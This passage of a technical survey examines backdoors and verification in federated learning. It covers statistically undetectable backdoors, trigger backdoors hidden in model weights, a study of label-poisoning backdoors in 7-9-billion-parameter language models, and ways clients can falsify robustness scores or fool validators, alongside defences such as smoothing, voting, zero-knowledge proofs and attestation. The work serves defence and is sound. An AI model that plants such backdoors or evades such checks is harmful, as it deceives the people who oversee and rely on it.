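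None of the white-box constructions in the 2022 paper covers a deep network trained with PGD. The CLWE construction also does not produce a robust model with an undetectably weak twin. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Such an attack must work about as well on honestly trained models, because otherwise its success rate could be used to distinguish them from backdoored ones. The honest models in this construction are therefore already weak, and the key gives its holder no advantage. The proof of undetectability still holds, but robust models are threatened only if such a backdoor is found for a training method that produces them.

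### Backdoors in deep networks

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues extended the undetectability results to deep networks, but for a different kind of weakness. Their backdoor allows large changes to the input that hardly change the output, unlike an ordinary adversarial example, so the network treats two distant inputs as almost identical. In a system that compares images, this could produce false matches.

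The first layer of their network multiplies the $n$ input values by a frozen random matrix $A$ with $m$ rows, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. The attacker picks a random list $z$ of +1s and −1s, then draws each row of $A$ so that its product with $z$ is almost zero. For any input $x$,

$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax,$$

so the later layers receive almost the same values for $x+z$ as for $x$. Training can set those layers freely as long as they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

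This backdoor is statistically undetectable, which means that even a test with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in detecting it, at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The backdoor's strength, meaning how much closer the key holder can bring two outputs than an efficient attacker without the key, grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$. Both guarantees need $n$ to be far larger than $m$. The demonstration on Fashion-MNIST used $n = 784$ inputs and $m = 256$ rows, so $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57 and $2^{n/m}$ is only about 8, and the guarantees are weak at that size.

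Other experiments planted far stronger backdoors. With 100 inputs and 10 to 30 rows, $Az$ had a length of about $10^{-10}$ for the planted $z$, while the best of three search methods got no lower than 0.03. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that backdoors this strong are no longer statistically undetectable. They think it plausible that efficient tests would still miss them, but nobody has proved this.

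Their paper says this asymmetry makes it impossible to certify the robustness of such networks. That is true of a certificate guaranteeing that distant inputs always get distinct outputs. Certificates against small changes remain possible, because the limits on how much each layer can stretch distances also limit their effect. Robust accuracy measures resistance to small changes, so this backdoor does not directly undermine it.

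Bogdanov and colleagues cite two more practical constructions, both from May 2026. These attacks modify a trained network instead of its starting weights, and they work on vision transformers and ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network.

In Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, the attacker adds a faint signal to some weights in the last layers and covers it with random noise. Adding a trigger pattern to an image then makes the network assign it to a class the attacker chose. On CIFAR-10 this worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of images, depending on the network. Across all the datasets, the attack lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 points, and an owner who knows what accuracy to expect might notice the larger losses. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

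Choudhary and colleagues also prove that detection is at least as hard as sparse PCA, but they compare the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has the same kind of noise added. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that training would not naturally produce such a copy. This is a serious limitation, because the proof does not rule out a test that detects the noise itself.

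Eggen and colleagues instead amplify a direction the network has already learned for separating two classes, and they change only the output layer. None of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. They conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable but do not prove it, and they assume that the inspector has no clean model for comparison.

### Who controls the randomness in a federation

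The server normally draws the initial weights and sends them to the clients, so a malicious server is in the position of the company that trains the bank's model, with the clients as the bank. A malicious minority of clients cannot use the white-box constructions in this way, because the random choices they control, such as the order of their training examples and the starting points for PGD, affect only their own updates.

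Even a malicious server would have difficulty using the constructions that tamper with initial randomness, because they need the random layer to stay frozen and ordinary federated adversarial training changes every layer in every round. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can survive such training. Federated fine-tuning with add-ons such as LoRA does keep the large pre-trained model frozen, but that model's weights come from earlier training, so the proofs for random layers don't apply to them. Attacks like the two from May 2026 could still work, and the attacker may then be the supplier of the pre-trained model, with an honest server and honest clients.

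A client could also try to install a finished backdoored model by getting Krum to select it, by waiting for a malicious majority, or by boosting its upload under plain averaging. The proofs of undetectability would not fully cover this case, because they concern an inspector who has only the finished model, whereas the server also has the previous model and usually the individual uploads. A boosted upload stands out even if the resulting model looks normal. If the earlier models were clean, the server's record of them also weakens the assumption by Eggen and colleagues that no clean model is available.

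Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that reach a model only through the labels of its training examples, as they would if a client falsified only its labels. An attacker can install such a backdoor only if training can teach the model which inputs count as triggers. In that case, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this.

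This rules out a signature-like secret for a client that trains as instructed on mislabelled data, but it does not cover a client that forges its update. It applies to working out the trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting a backdoor. To work out the rule, the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, which a federated server that never sees its clients' data might get only after an attack.

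### Verified randomness

A proof that someone ran the training algorithm correctly does not rule out the CLWE backdoor unless the proof also covers the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to secure those numbers. The party checking the training can supply them, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest.

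Joint generation of the initial weights would suit a consortium of hospitals. Each hospital could publish a sealed random number and open it only after all the others had published theirs. If the hospitals add the numbers and keep only the last digits of the sum, the result is random as long as at least one hospital chose its number honestly. A public formula could then expand the result into the initial weights, which every hospital could recompute with little computation because no training has yet taken place. The group would also need a rule for a member that sees the other numbers and refuses to open its own.

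This secures only the random numbers. It does not protect against forged updates, falsified data or later changes to the weights by the server. Goldwasser and colleagues also note that verified training suits a provider that supplies only computing power. If the clients rely on the provider's expertise to choose the training method, they have no agreed procedure to check the training against.

Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gradient descent has no effect on most natural versions of the signature checker, for the same reason that PGD cannot find its triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that running three copies of any network side by side and taking a majority vote makes it immune to gradient descent. Changing a single weight affects at most one copy, so the output stays the same and every gradient is zero. In a federation, clients would soon notice if their training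 changed nothing, but they might miss a small checker that stayed fixed while the rest of the network learned.

### Smoothing at test time

Randomised smoothing tries to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. For each input, the owner adds random noise many times, runs the model on every noisy copy and averages the answers. If the original outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged model $\bar h$ satisfies

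$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|,$$

where $e\approx2.718$ and $\|x-x'\|$ is the ordinary straight-line distance. This holds for every model, even one that an attacker designed. It does not contradict the argument about certifiers, because the guarantee is for the averaged model and says nothing about the original.

Averaging reduces accuracy, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the added error is at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values and $L$ limits how quickly the correct answer can change with the input. This second bound requires assumptions about the data, but the owner can measure the averaged model's accuracy on test images.

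On photographs, the noise needed can be very large. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74. Keeping the output from changing by more than 1 then requires a $\sigma$ of about 6.7 under this bound, when the whole range from black to white is only 1. Sharper bounds need less noise, but more protection still lowers accuracy. Getting the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence also takes a lot of computation, about 1,060 runs of the model for every input by the 2022 paper's estimate.

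The owner must also know roughly how large a change the backdoor uses. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can design a backdoor that needs a larger change than the smoothing covers. An attacker can also target the noise. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) describes two attacks on randomised smoothing by someone who can influence the random number generator. The standard randomness tests from NIST, the US standards institute, did not detect them at their default settings. If a malicious server supplies the smoothing software along with the model, the owner should generate the noise independently.

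*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing backdoors by exploiting known structure in the correct answers. If the correct answer is a linear function $f$ of the input, for instance, then $f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$ for any $r$. The owner can pick $r$ at random and query the model at $x+r$ and $r$ instead of at $x$. Each query looks random on its own, so an input the attacker prepared never reaches the model directly. The method needs no access to the weights and works even on undetectable backdoors. However, it only works for tasks with suitable structure, and nobody knows a comparable rule for recognising objects in photographs.

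## Robustness scores reported by the participants themselves

PGD, AutoAttack and certification all need labelled test data similar to the data the model will receive in use, and the server in a federation often has none. The server can instead send the model to the clients, have each client attack the model on its own data, and combine the robust accuracies they report. This gives a score based on realistic data, but any client can falsify the accuracy it reports.

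### Why the server asks its clients

Soltani, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning*, describe the assumption that the server holds test data as strong and, in many settings, impractical. Even data that once represented the clients can go out of date. Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *SLVR*, give the example of a hospital whose patient population changes after a disease outbreak.

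In *FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), the server uses its own data to score each client's update, with as few as ten examples per class, and the method reportedly withstood 80% malicious clients. A test set this small may be enough to spot a ruined update, but it gives only a rough robustness score. On CIFAR-10, ten examples per class is only 100 images, so a model with a true robust accuracy of 50% could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%.

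### How a client can distort its score

The simplest way for a participant to manipulate the robustness evaluation is to report a false score. The server has no access to the images or the adversarial attack used in the evaluation, so it cannot check the score.

A client can also run a weak test, such as ordinary PGD on a model with masked gradients, and truthfully report the result. An honest client with old software might run the same test by mistake.

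A client can also inflate its score by choosing easy test data. Suppose a model has a robust accuracy of 5% on a client's 1,000 images. The client attacks all of them, keeps the 50 that the model still classifies correctly, and reports 100% robust accuracy on a test set of 50 images.

Malicious clients may also report scores that are too low, to make the server throw away a good model.

### Mean and median

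Suppose the true robust accuracy is 5% for everyone, and 10 of 40 clients report 95%. The mean becomes

$$\frac{30\times5\%+10\times95\%}{40}=27.5\%.$$

The median is still 5%, because the 20th and 21st lowest reports both come from honest clients. Weighting the mean by how much data each client claims to hold makes it less accurate. If the ten liars each claim ten times as much data as each honest client, the weighted mean rises to 74%.

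The median works here because the honest clients' scores agree. When their data differ, their true scores differ, and the false reports can shift the median from one honest value to another. The table keeps the ten false reports of 95% and varies the scores of the 30 honest clients.

| Honest scores | Mean, honest only → all reports | Median, honest only → all reports |
|---|---|---|
| All 5% | 5% → 27.5% | 5% → 5% |
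| Evenly spread from 0% to 58% | 29% → 45.5% | 29% → 39% |
| 18 clients at 5%, 12 at 60% | 27% → 44% | 5% → 60% |

In the last row, the median does worse than the mean. The liars also don't need to report a conspicuous 95%. Ten reports of 60% would move the median just as far and look exactly like the reports from the 12 honest clients.

Rules for combining model updates have the same weakness. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) describes an attack that gets past median-based defences by exploiting differences between clients' data.

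A server that knows there are at most ten liars can calculate a range for the median of the honest reports. This median must lie between the average of the 15th and 16th lowest reports, which it equals if the ten highest reports are false, and the average of the 25th and 26th, which it equals if the ten lowest are false. This gives exactly 5% in the first row and a range from 5% to 60% in the last. A range that wide is of little use as a score, but the reports don't support a narrower one.

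### Looking for suspicious reports

Another approach is to watch each client's reports over time. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) flags clients whose reported loss suddenly departs from its trend and reduces their influence for several rounds. In its experiment, the malicious client produced clear spikes because it behaved normally during a warm-up period before it began to lie. A client that lied steadily from the first round would not produce these spikes.

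*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* tested less obvious false reports. On MNIST, 40% of 200 clients reported losses up to one standard deviation below the honest clients' average, which delayed their exclusion only from about round 22 to round 28. However, these clients also sent updates that pointed in almost exactly the wrong direction, and the method uses both updates and losses. A client that trained properly and misreported only its score would be much harder to detect.

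### BaFFLe

The server can also ask clients to vote on a model instead of reporting a numerical score. In *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020), ten randomly chosen clients check the new shared model in every round. Each client receives the new model and the last 21 accepted models, and measures how the error rate for each class changed from one model to the next. If the latest change is unusual compared with the earlier ones, the client votes to reject the new model. The server discards it if at least $q$ clients vote to reject.

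Of the $n$ validators, $n_M$ may be malicious. The quorum has to satisfy

$$n_M<q\le n-n_M,$$

so that the liars can neither reject a good model by themselves nor block the rejection of a bad one. With ten validators and three liars, $q$ can be anything from 4 to 7.

This assumes that every honest validator judges correctly. If a share $\rho$ of them miss the attack, the rest must still outnumber the liars:

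$$(1-\rho)(n-n_M)>n_M,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n_M<\frac{(1-\rho)\,n}{2-\rho}.$$

Against an attacker who knew the defence, up to half of the validators missed the attack in most cases. Setting this share at $\rho=0.5$ gives a limit of 3.33 liars among ten validators, so Andreina and colleagues put the tolerance at three. With three liars, an average of 3.5 honest validators would vote to reject, which is barely more than the number of liars and fewer than the quorum of five that the experiments used by default. The tolerance was also calculated rather than tested, since the attacker in the experiments was a single client that submitted a poisoned model.

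The attack was a backdoor that made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds. On CIFAR-10, validators who compared each model with about 20 predecessors caught every attempt and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of honest models. A server checking alone on its own small dataset wrongly rejected 11% to 19%. When the attacker adjusted the model until it looked normal on the attacker's own data, clients and server voting together still caught every attempt, but the server alone missed a third of attempts in two of three set-ups. The attacker could not see the other clients' data, so it could not make the model look normal on that data.

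Validators base these votes on errors on unaltered images. An attack that removes robustness in one step might be noticed if clean accuracy jumps, but a gradual attack might not. Validators could compare error rates under PGD instead, but each would then have to attack about 20 models as well as download them, which takes about 200 megabytes.

### FLShield

Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023), in *FLShield*, object that BaFFLe can only accept or reject a whole round. An attacker who poisons every round could therefore stop training altogether. Their own system has clients evaluate candidate models before the server combines the updates:

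1. The server blends each client's update with similar updates from others, by default 25% of the client's own and 75% of the rest. This makes it harder for validators to reconstruct anyone's training data.
2. Validators report how much each blended model changes the loss on each class, compared with the previous shared model.
3. The server discards reports that are outliers, averages the remaining ones, and ranks the models by their worst class.
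4. It keeps the updates behind the top half, limits their size and averages them.

Reporting losses by class partly solves the median's problem. A client with mostly pictures of cats and one with mostly pictures of ships may get very different overall losses from the same model, but similar losses on cats. In a test with ten groups of clients, each with a different main class, reports from different groups were almost as close together as reports from the same group (average distances of 0.0128 and 0.0126), which makes false reports stand out more. This corrects for different mixes of classes, but a hospital with an old scanner might still have higher losses than the others on every class.

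Usually 40% of the clients in the tests were malicious, and at most 45%. Kabir and colleagues also let the validators lie with full knowledge of the defence. In one attack, the validators optimised their reports to pass the outlier filter while promoting poisoned models, and in the other they changed their true results as little as possible. On CIFAR-10, the server still caught 100% of the malicious updates in all but one combination of attack and defence, where it caught 90%. Without the outlier filter, it caught 10% in the case they tested, and the model recognised 15.7% of images from the class under attack, down from 83.4%.

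This is better evidence about lying validators than BaFFLe offers, because the validators actually lied. It doesn't show that the filter would protect a robustness score, since the attacks were backdoors, false labels and updates meant to ruin the model. One result suggests that robust accuracy would be a poor metric for validators to report. When validators reported changes in accuracy instead of loss, the server accepted 26% of the malicious models instead of none. Accuracy depends only on whether each answer is right, so it misses smaller changes that show up in the loss.

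### Securing the calculation

Several systems prevent clients from inventing a result by controlling how they compute it. In *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022), each client checks the others' models inside a protected area of its processor, which can show the server what code it is running. The code examines the outputs of every layer for signs of a backdoor and then votes. But the client supplies the test data, and Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client can manipulate its vote by altering that data. The hardware keeps the models confidential, but the server still has to filter the votes.

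*SLVR* uses secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the inputs. A client splits each number into random shares. For example, it could split 7 into 52, 90 and 65, which add up to 207, and the last two digits of that sum give back the 7. Someone who holds only one or two of the shares learns nothing about the 7. The computers use such shares to measure each client's model on other clients' data, so no client can make up an accuracy, although it can still choose misleading data.

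To limit the damage, a committee of $2m_c+1$ clients supplies the data for checking each model, where $m_c$ is the number of malicious clients. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, the committee has 21 members, at least 11 of them honest. The system drops the five highest and five lowest scores and averages the other 11. This can fail despite the honest majority, because if all ten malicious clients were on the committee, five of their scores could remain in the average. With random selection, only about one committee in 200 would have more than five malicious members.

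Choi and colleagues tested a worst case in which malicious clients could set the scores computed on their own data to any value. With 10% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, their defence had an accuracy of 73.3%, compared with 12% to 29% for four other defences, each facing an attack designed for it. This is accuracy on unaltered images despite malicious clients, though their paper calls it "robust accuracy". Measuring resistance to adversarial examples would require running PGD on shared data as well, which would take far more computation.

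### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography also lets a client prove a result without sending its data anywhere. This usually involves a commitment, which fixes a file without revealing it. The client adds a long random number to the file and publishes a hash of the two, a short fingerprint such as the 256-bit output of SHA-256. Nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash, so the client cannot swap the file later. The random number stops others from checking guesses about the file's contents against the hash.

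A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An honest prover can always convince the verifier (completeness), and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted (soundness).

To prove the result of a calculation, the prover breaks it down into additions and multiplications, which together are called a circuit. If one step multiplies a weight of 3 by a secret input of 2, the prover fills in 6 and must show that the third number is the product of the first two. It does the same for every other step. A zk-SNARK combines all of this into one short message that the verifier can check quickly. The guarantee covers only the steps in the circuit, and the prover is free to choose any secret value that the circuit does not constrain.

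### ZKP-FedEval

*ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs when clients evaluate the model. The server publishes the model, a loss threshold $T$ and a fresh number for the round, which stops clients from reusing old proofs. Each client calculates its average loss and sends a proof if the loss is below $T$. The server then counts the valid proofs. In the full design, the circuit compares hashes to check that the client used the published model, runs the model on the client's data, calculates the loss and compares it with $T$.

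On MNIST, a client took 0.4 to 0.5 seconds to evaluate the model and generate a proof. Each proof was 0.79 KiB, and the server took about 0.3 seconds to check it. On a dataset of human activities recorded by phone sensors, the reported proof size was 0.26 KiB. This smaller figure is probably an average that includes clients that sent nothing, because it is almost exactly a third of 0.79 and only a third of the clients in that summary had valid proofs.

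The overhead is low because the circuit that Commey and colleagues built checks only the threshold, not the model's calculations or the loss, which they list as a limitation. A client whose true loss is 5.0 can enter 0.1 and produce a valid proof that 0.1 is below 0.5. In their security analysis, they conclude that malicious clients cannot falsely claim a loss below the threshold, but this would hold only for the full design. The prototype protects against lying no better than an ordinary report does, and its timings are weak evidence of how long a complete proof would take.

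Even a genuine proof that the loss is below a threshold would guarantee little about accuracy. When a model gets an image wrong, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that image is at least $\ln 2\approx0.693$. If the average loss is below 0.5, at most $0.5/0.693=72\%$ of the answers can be wrong, which guarantees an accuracy of only 28%. The other two thresholds in the experiments, 1.0 and 1.5, guarantee nothing about accuracy. The same calculation applies to robust accuracy if the client measures the loss on adversarial examples.

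### What a complete proof would leave open

Even if the circuit covered the whole calculation, the client with 1,000 images could run it on only the 50 easy ones and prove a perfect score. It could not pick them this way if it had to commit to its test data before seeing the model, but it could still commit to blank images, or to images that its accomplices then train the model to handle. A scanner that signed every picture it took would rule out invented images, but the client could still leave out the difficult ones.

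The attack is harder to verify. If the client makes the adversarial examples outside the circuit and proves only the model's accuracy on them, it can leave the images unaltered and pass off clean accuracy as robust accuracy. The circuit therefore has to include the attack, which for 40-step PGD adds 40 forward and backward passes per image to the final test. Even then, the proof would establish only the model's accuracy against that attack. A client could honestly prove that the distilled MNIST model from 2020 scored about 82% under ordinary PGD, although the model had almost no real robustness.

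Proving that a model is weak is much easier. A client that has found an adversarial example only has to show that the original image is in its committed data, that the change is within the budget, and that the model's answer changes. The proof doesn't depend on how the client found the example, so the circuit can leave out the attack. A malicious client could still make a good model look bad by choosing images near the border between two classes, but it could not invent a failure.

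## Proofs and hardware reports that participants trained as instructed

Many of the attacks described so far depend on uploading parameters that did not come from the prescribed training. A server could guard against them by requiring evidence of how each client produced its update. This evidence could be a zero-knowledge proof, which keeps the client's data private, or a report signed by a security chip in the client's device. Both can show that the client followed the training procedure, but not that its data were sound.

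### Proving every training step

In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) presented Kaizen, which proves that a neural network came from correct training on a committed dataset. They designed it for a single trainer, but a client in a federation could use it too. The client would commit to its training data and start from the shared model $W_0$. At each step it takes a small batch $B_t$ of the committed data and updates the weights by gradient descent:

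$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta\,\nabla_W L(W_t,B_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The client then commits to $W_{t+1}$ and proves that it follows from $W_t$ and the batch. Each new proof also covers the ones before it, so the server checks a single short proof at the end, however many steps the client took.

Most of the work in a training step is computing large sums, because every entry of a matrix product is a sum. Kaizen relies on sumcheck, a technique that spares the verifier from adding up the terms. Suppose the client claims that $g(x,y)=2x+3y+xy$ adds up to 11 over the four cases in which $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1.

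1. The client sends $p(x)=g(x,0)+g(x,1)=5x+3$. The server checks that $p(0)+p(1)=3+8=11$.
2. The server picks a random $x$, say 4. The client now has to show that $g(4,0)+g(4,1)=p(4)=23$.
3. The client sends $q(y)=g(4,y)=7y+8$. The server checks that $q(0)+q(1)=8+15=23$.
4. The server picks a random $y$, say 5, and checks that $g(4,5)=q(5)=43$.

A client that claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false $p$. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false $p$ would almost certainly differ from the true one at a random $x$ from a huge range. The client would then have to make another false claim, and the last check would expose it. A sum with a million terms needs only 20 such rounds. In a real proof, the client opens its commitment at the random point, so the server never needs the data.

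Producing a proof of training takes far longer than checking it. The February 2024 version of Kaizen took 22 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image network with 10 million parameters, using batches of 16 images. The finished proof was 1.36 megabytes, and the server could check it in about a tenth of a second. A client holding 500 CIFAR-10 images, a hundredth of the training set, would need 32 steps for one pass over them, or nearly 12 hours of proving. At one pass per round, 200 rounds would take more than three months.

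Other designs may be much faster. An announcement published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2023) describes zkDL, which takes less than a minute per step for a 16-layer network with 200 million parameters. zkDL may not handle VGG-11 in seconds, though, because parameter counts are a poor guide to the work involved when a convolutional network such as VGG-11 uses each weight at many positions in the image.

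### A cheaper proof that covers only the result

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid the cost of proving each step. The title promises a proof of training for large language models, but the method proves only how the finished model performs:

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the model's loss or a safety score, and a range of acceptable values.
2. The trainer commits to the model's weights.
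3. The auditor reveals the test texts, too late for the trainer to adjust the weights to them.
4. The trainer runs the model on the texts and proves, layer by layer, that the committed weights give the claimed value.

The table compares what each system proves. The second row gives the figures that Liang and colleagues quote from a later version of Kaizen.

| System | Model size | Time to produce the proof | What it covers |
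|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen, February 2024 | 10 million parameters | 22 minutes per step | Every training step |
| Kaizen, later version | 10.1 million | 15 minutes per step, plus 4 for commitments | Every training step |
| zkDL | 200 million | Under 1 minute per step | Every training step |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds, plus 2 to 3 minutes to commit the weights | One run of the finished model |
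| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds, plus the commitment | One run of the finished model |

The zkLLMPoT times are for a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). Liang and colleagues estimated the times for a whole proof by adding up separate benchmarks of each type of operation on synthetic numbers.

The proof is fast because it establishes a much weaker statement. It would be valid however the client obtained its weights. If the chosen measure were loss on unaltered inputs, a client that had removed the model's robustness could still pass with a valid proof.

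### Replaying a sample of steps

A server can also save work by checking only some of the updates. In *OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), each client commits to its training data before training and to its gradient in every round. The system then picks updates at random, and a committee recomputes them under secure multi-party computation, so that no member sees the data. A client that fails the check loses a deposit.

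The repeated calculation never matches the client's exactly, because graphics processors and multi-party computation round numbers differently. Su and colleagues therefore ran honest training both ways in advance and recorded how far the gradients differed. The limits they set from the first 100 steps also held for other datasets and hardware. The committee rejects any gradient that differs by more than these limits.

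In tests, the checker rejected every forged gradient and accepted every honest one. The forgeries included reused, reversed and enlarged gradients, and some optimised with PGD to stay within the limits. PGD was used here to attack the checker, while the clients themselves did ordinary training.

These results assume that the committee checks every forged update. The large speedups come from checking only 1% of updates. For a small network with five clients, this made the system about 99 times faster than repeating everything and 626 times faster than a zero-knowledge alternative. At that rate, an attacker who needs one round to replace the shared model has a 99% chance of escaping detection. The gradual attack on the trimmed mean, with ten attackers over 20 rounds, involves 200 forged updates, and the chance of catching at least one is $1-0.99^{200}$, or 87%.

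The deposit is meant to make up for the low rate. If a successful forgery is worth $G$ to the client and a failed one costs a deposit $D$, cheating stops paying when

$$0.01\,D>0.99\,G,$$

so the deposit must be more than 99 times the gain. This could deter a client that skips training to save money. It is less likely to deter a saboteur, who may value the damage far more than any deposit the other members could afford.

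### Proofs about the server

Several federated systems described as verifiable check something other than training. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) have the server prove that it combined the updates correctly. Each client publishes commitments to its update, scaled to a standard length, and to the original length. The server adds up the scaled updates and computes how closely each one $w_i$ points in the same direction as the total $\bar w$:

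$$\cos(\bar w,w_i)=\frac{\langle\bar w,w_i\rangle}{\|\bar w\|\,\|w_i\|}.$$

The server excludes updates whose similarity falls below a threshold and averages the rest. It then proves that it computed the similarities correctly, applied the threshold to every client and averaged exactly the accepted updates. The proofs don't reveal which clients it excluded, but the server still sees every update.

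The system proves very little about the clients. An optional extension has each client prove that it scaled its update correctly, but not how it obtained that update. *VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) similarly has clients prove that they encrypted their models correctly, which helps privacy but is not evidence that they trained honestly.

Lesaignoux and colleagues chose this filter because it is easy to prove in zero knowledge. Krum and the median need sorting or many comparisons, which take a lot of computation to prove. Against six attacks on three datasets, the filter lost an average of 2.7 points of ordinary accuracy, compared with 2.8 for the median and 4.1 for Krum. At the scales tested, the server could produce the proofs within minutes, but they took up hundreds of megabytes. The overhead grows with the number of clients multiplied by the number of parameters.

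None of these tests measured robust accuracy. The filter also doesn't rule out model replacement, because it compares only the directions of updates, and the server restores each accepted update to its original length before averaging. An attacker could still multiply an update's length by 40 if its direction stayed close enough to everyone else's.

The proofs are more useful against a dishonest server. A server that replaced the average with a backdoored model could not produce a valid proof. This would protect hospitals that don't trust the company running their federation, although the initial weights would still have to be generated with verified randomness.

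### Remote attestation

Hardware offers a much cheaper kind of evidence. Many processors contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other software on the machine cannot read or alter. Intel's version is called SGX and ARM's is called TrustZone. Remote attestation lets such a processor report to someone else what it ran:

1. The server sends the device a fresh random number, so that the device cannot reuse an old report.
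2. The processor computes a hash of the code in the protected area.
3. The code runs, and the processor signs the hash, the result and the random number with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expected.

The server must trust the manufacturer, the chip and the program. A signature shows which program ran, but someone still has to check that the program does what it should.

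In *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied this to clients with a system called Sentinel. Training runs in the ordinary part of the device, while a small recorder in the protected area logs the program's control flow, meaning every jump, function call and return. The recorder also tracks critical variables. The learning rate, batch size and loaded dataset must stay unchanged, the loss must come from a forward pass, and only the optimiser, the part of the program that applies the gradients, may change the weights.

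At the end of the round, the protected area signs the log together with the model update. The server compares the log with the path that honest training would take and discards the update if they differ.

Sentinel reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks to 0% in all eight test settings. In one setting, each client had only half of the CIFAR-10 classes and attackers redirected the program to a malicious optimiser. Without Sentinel, the backdoor in that setting worked 38.5% of the time with plain averaging, 59.5% with the median and 99.9% with Krum. Sentinel's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the attacks changed exactly what the recorder monitors. But it illustrates an advantage over robust aggregation, because the check doesn't depend on honest updates looking alike.

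The overhead was small. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, training took 8.7% to 20% longer and used less than 1% more memory. Each log was 2 to 119 kilobytes, and the server needed at most 6.3 milliseconds to check it.

Sentinel's main weakness is its assumptions about what can be trusted. Zhang, Jin and colleagues assume that attackers break into devices through software flaws, as might happen to military drones or sensors. They trust the monitoring code and the privileged software that manages the device's memory, and they don't defend against physical attacks. But a dishonest hospital would administer its own machines and could replace the privileged software, so Sentinel is better suited to hijacked devices than to dishonest owners.

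Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, put the protected area on the server instead. Their aim is privacy, so the server adds noise to the combined updates, and the noise in each round is related to the noise in earlier rounds. The protected program cannot reliably detect that its saved state is out of date, so a dishonest operator could restart it from an old state, repeat a round with different clients and use the two results to work out the noise.

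Randomly chosen clients therefore check the state in every round, and the program releases its result only if they approve. To fool them, the operator would need enough accomplices among them. As a simplified example, if a tenth of all clients were accomplices and eight random auditors had to approve, the chance that all eight were accomplices would be $0.1^8$, or one in 100 million. Takagi and Hasegawa give the same figure as an example of the failure rate their system can reach. They also found that auditing adds only a small, constant amount of work for each client.

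This design is practical for phones because only the server needs special hardware. But it verifies what the server did with the updates, not how the clients trained.

### What adversarial training adds

No published system appears to have verified adversarial training. The closest is *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), which trains and tests a model inside an Intel SGX protected area. The processor signs statements about the training data, the training settings and the model's robust accuracy. Unlike Sentinel, Laminator assumes that the person being checked controls everything on the machine outside the protected area. It is meant for a single model provider, but a hospital could in principle run adversarial training this way and send the signed statements to the server. The robust accuracy is measured on a test set containing adversarial examples, so the server would also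 need to know how those examples were made.

The first problem with zero-knowledge proofs is the time they take. With ten PGD steps, a client runs eleven forward and backward passes per batch instead of one. If proving time rises in proportion, Kaizen's 22 minutes per step become about four hours, and the client with 500 images would need more than five days to prove one pass over its data. A purpose-built proof could be somewhat faster, because the PGD steps need gradients for the pixels but not for the weights. If the forward pass and the two kinds of gradient each take about the same time to prove, the factor falls from eleven to about eight.

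The proof also has to cover the attack's settings. A client that was free to choose them could set the number of PGD steps to zero and still prove that it had trained correctly. The statement being proved must fix the perturbation budget, the number and size of the steps, the share of adversarial examples in each batch and the source of the random starting points. It must also fix the loss function and the softmax temperature, or a client could prove that it had correctly trained a distilled model at temperature 100.

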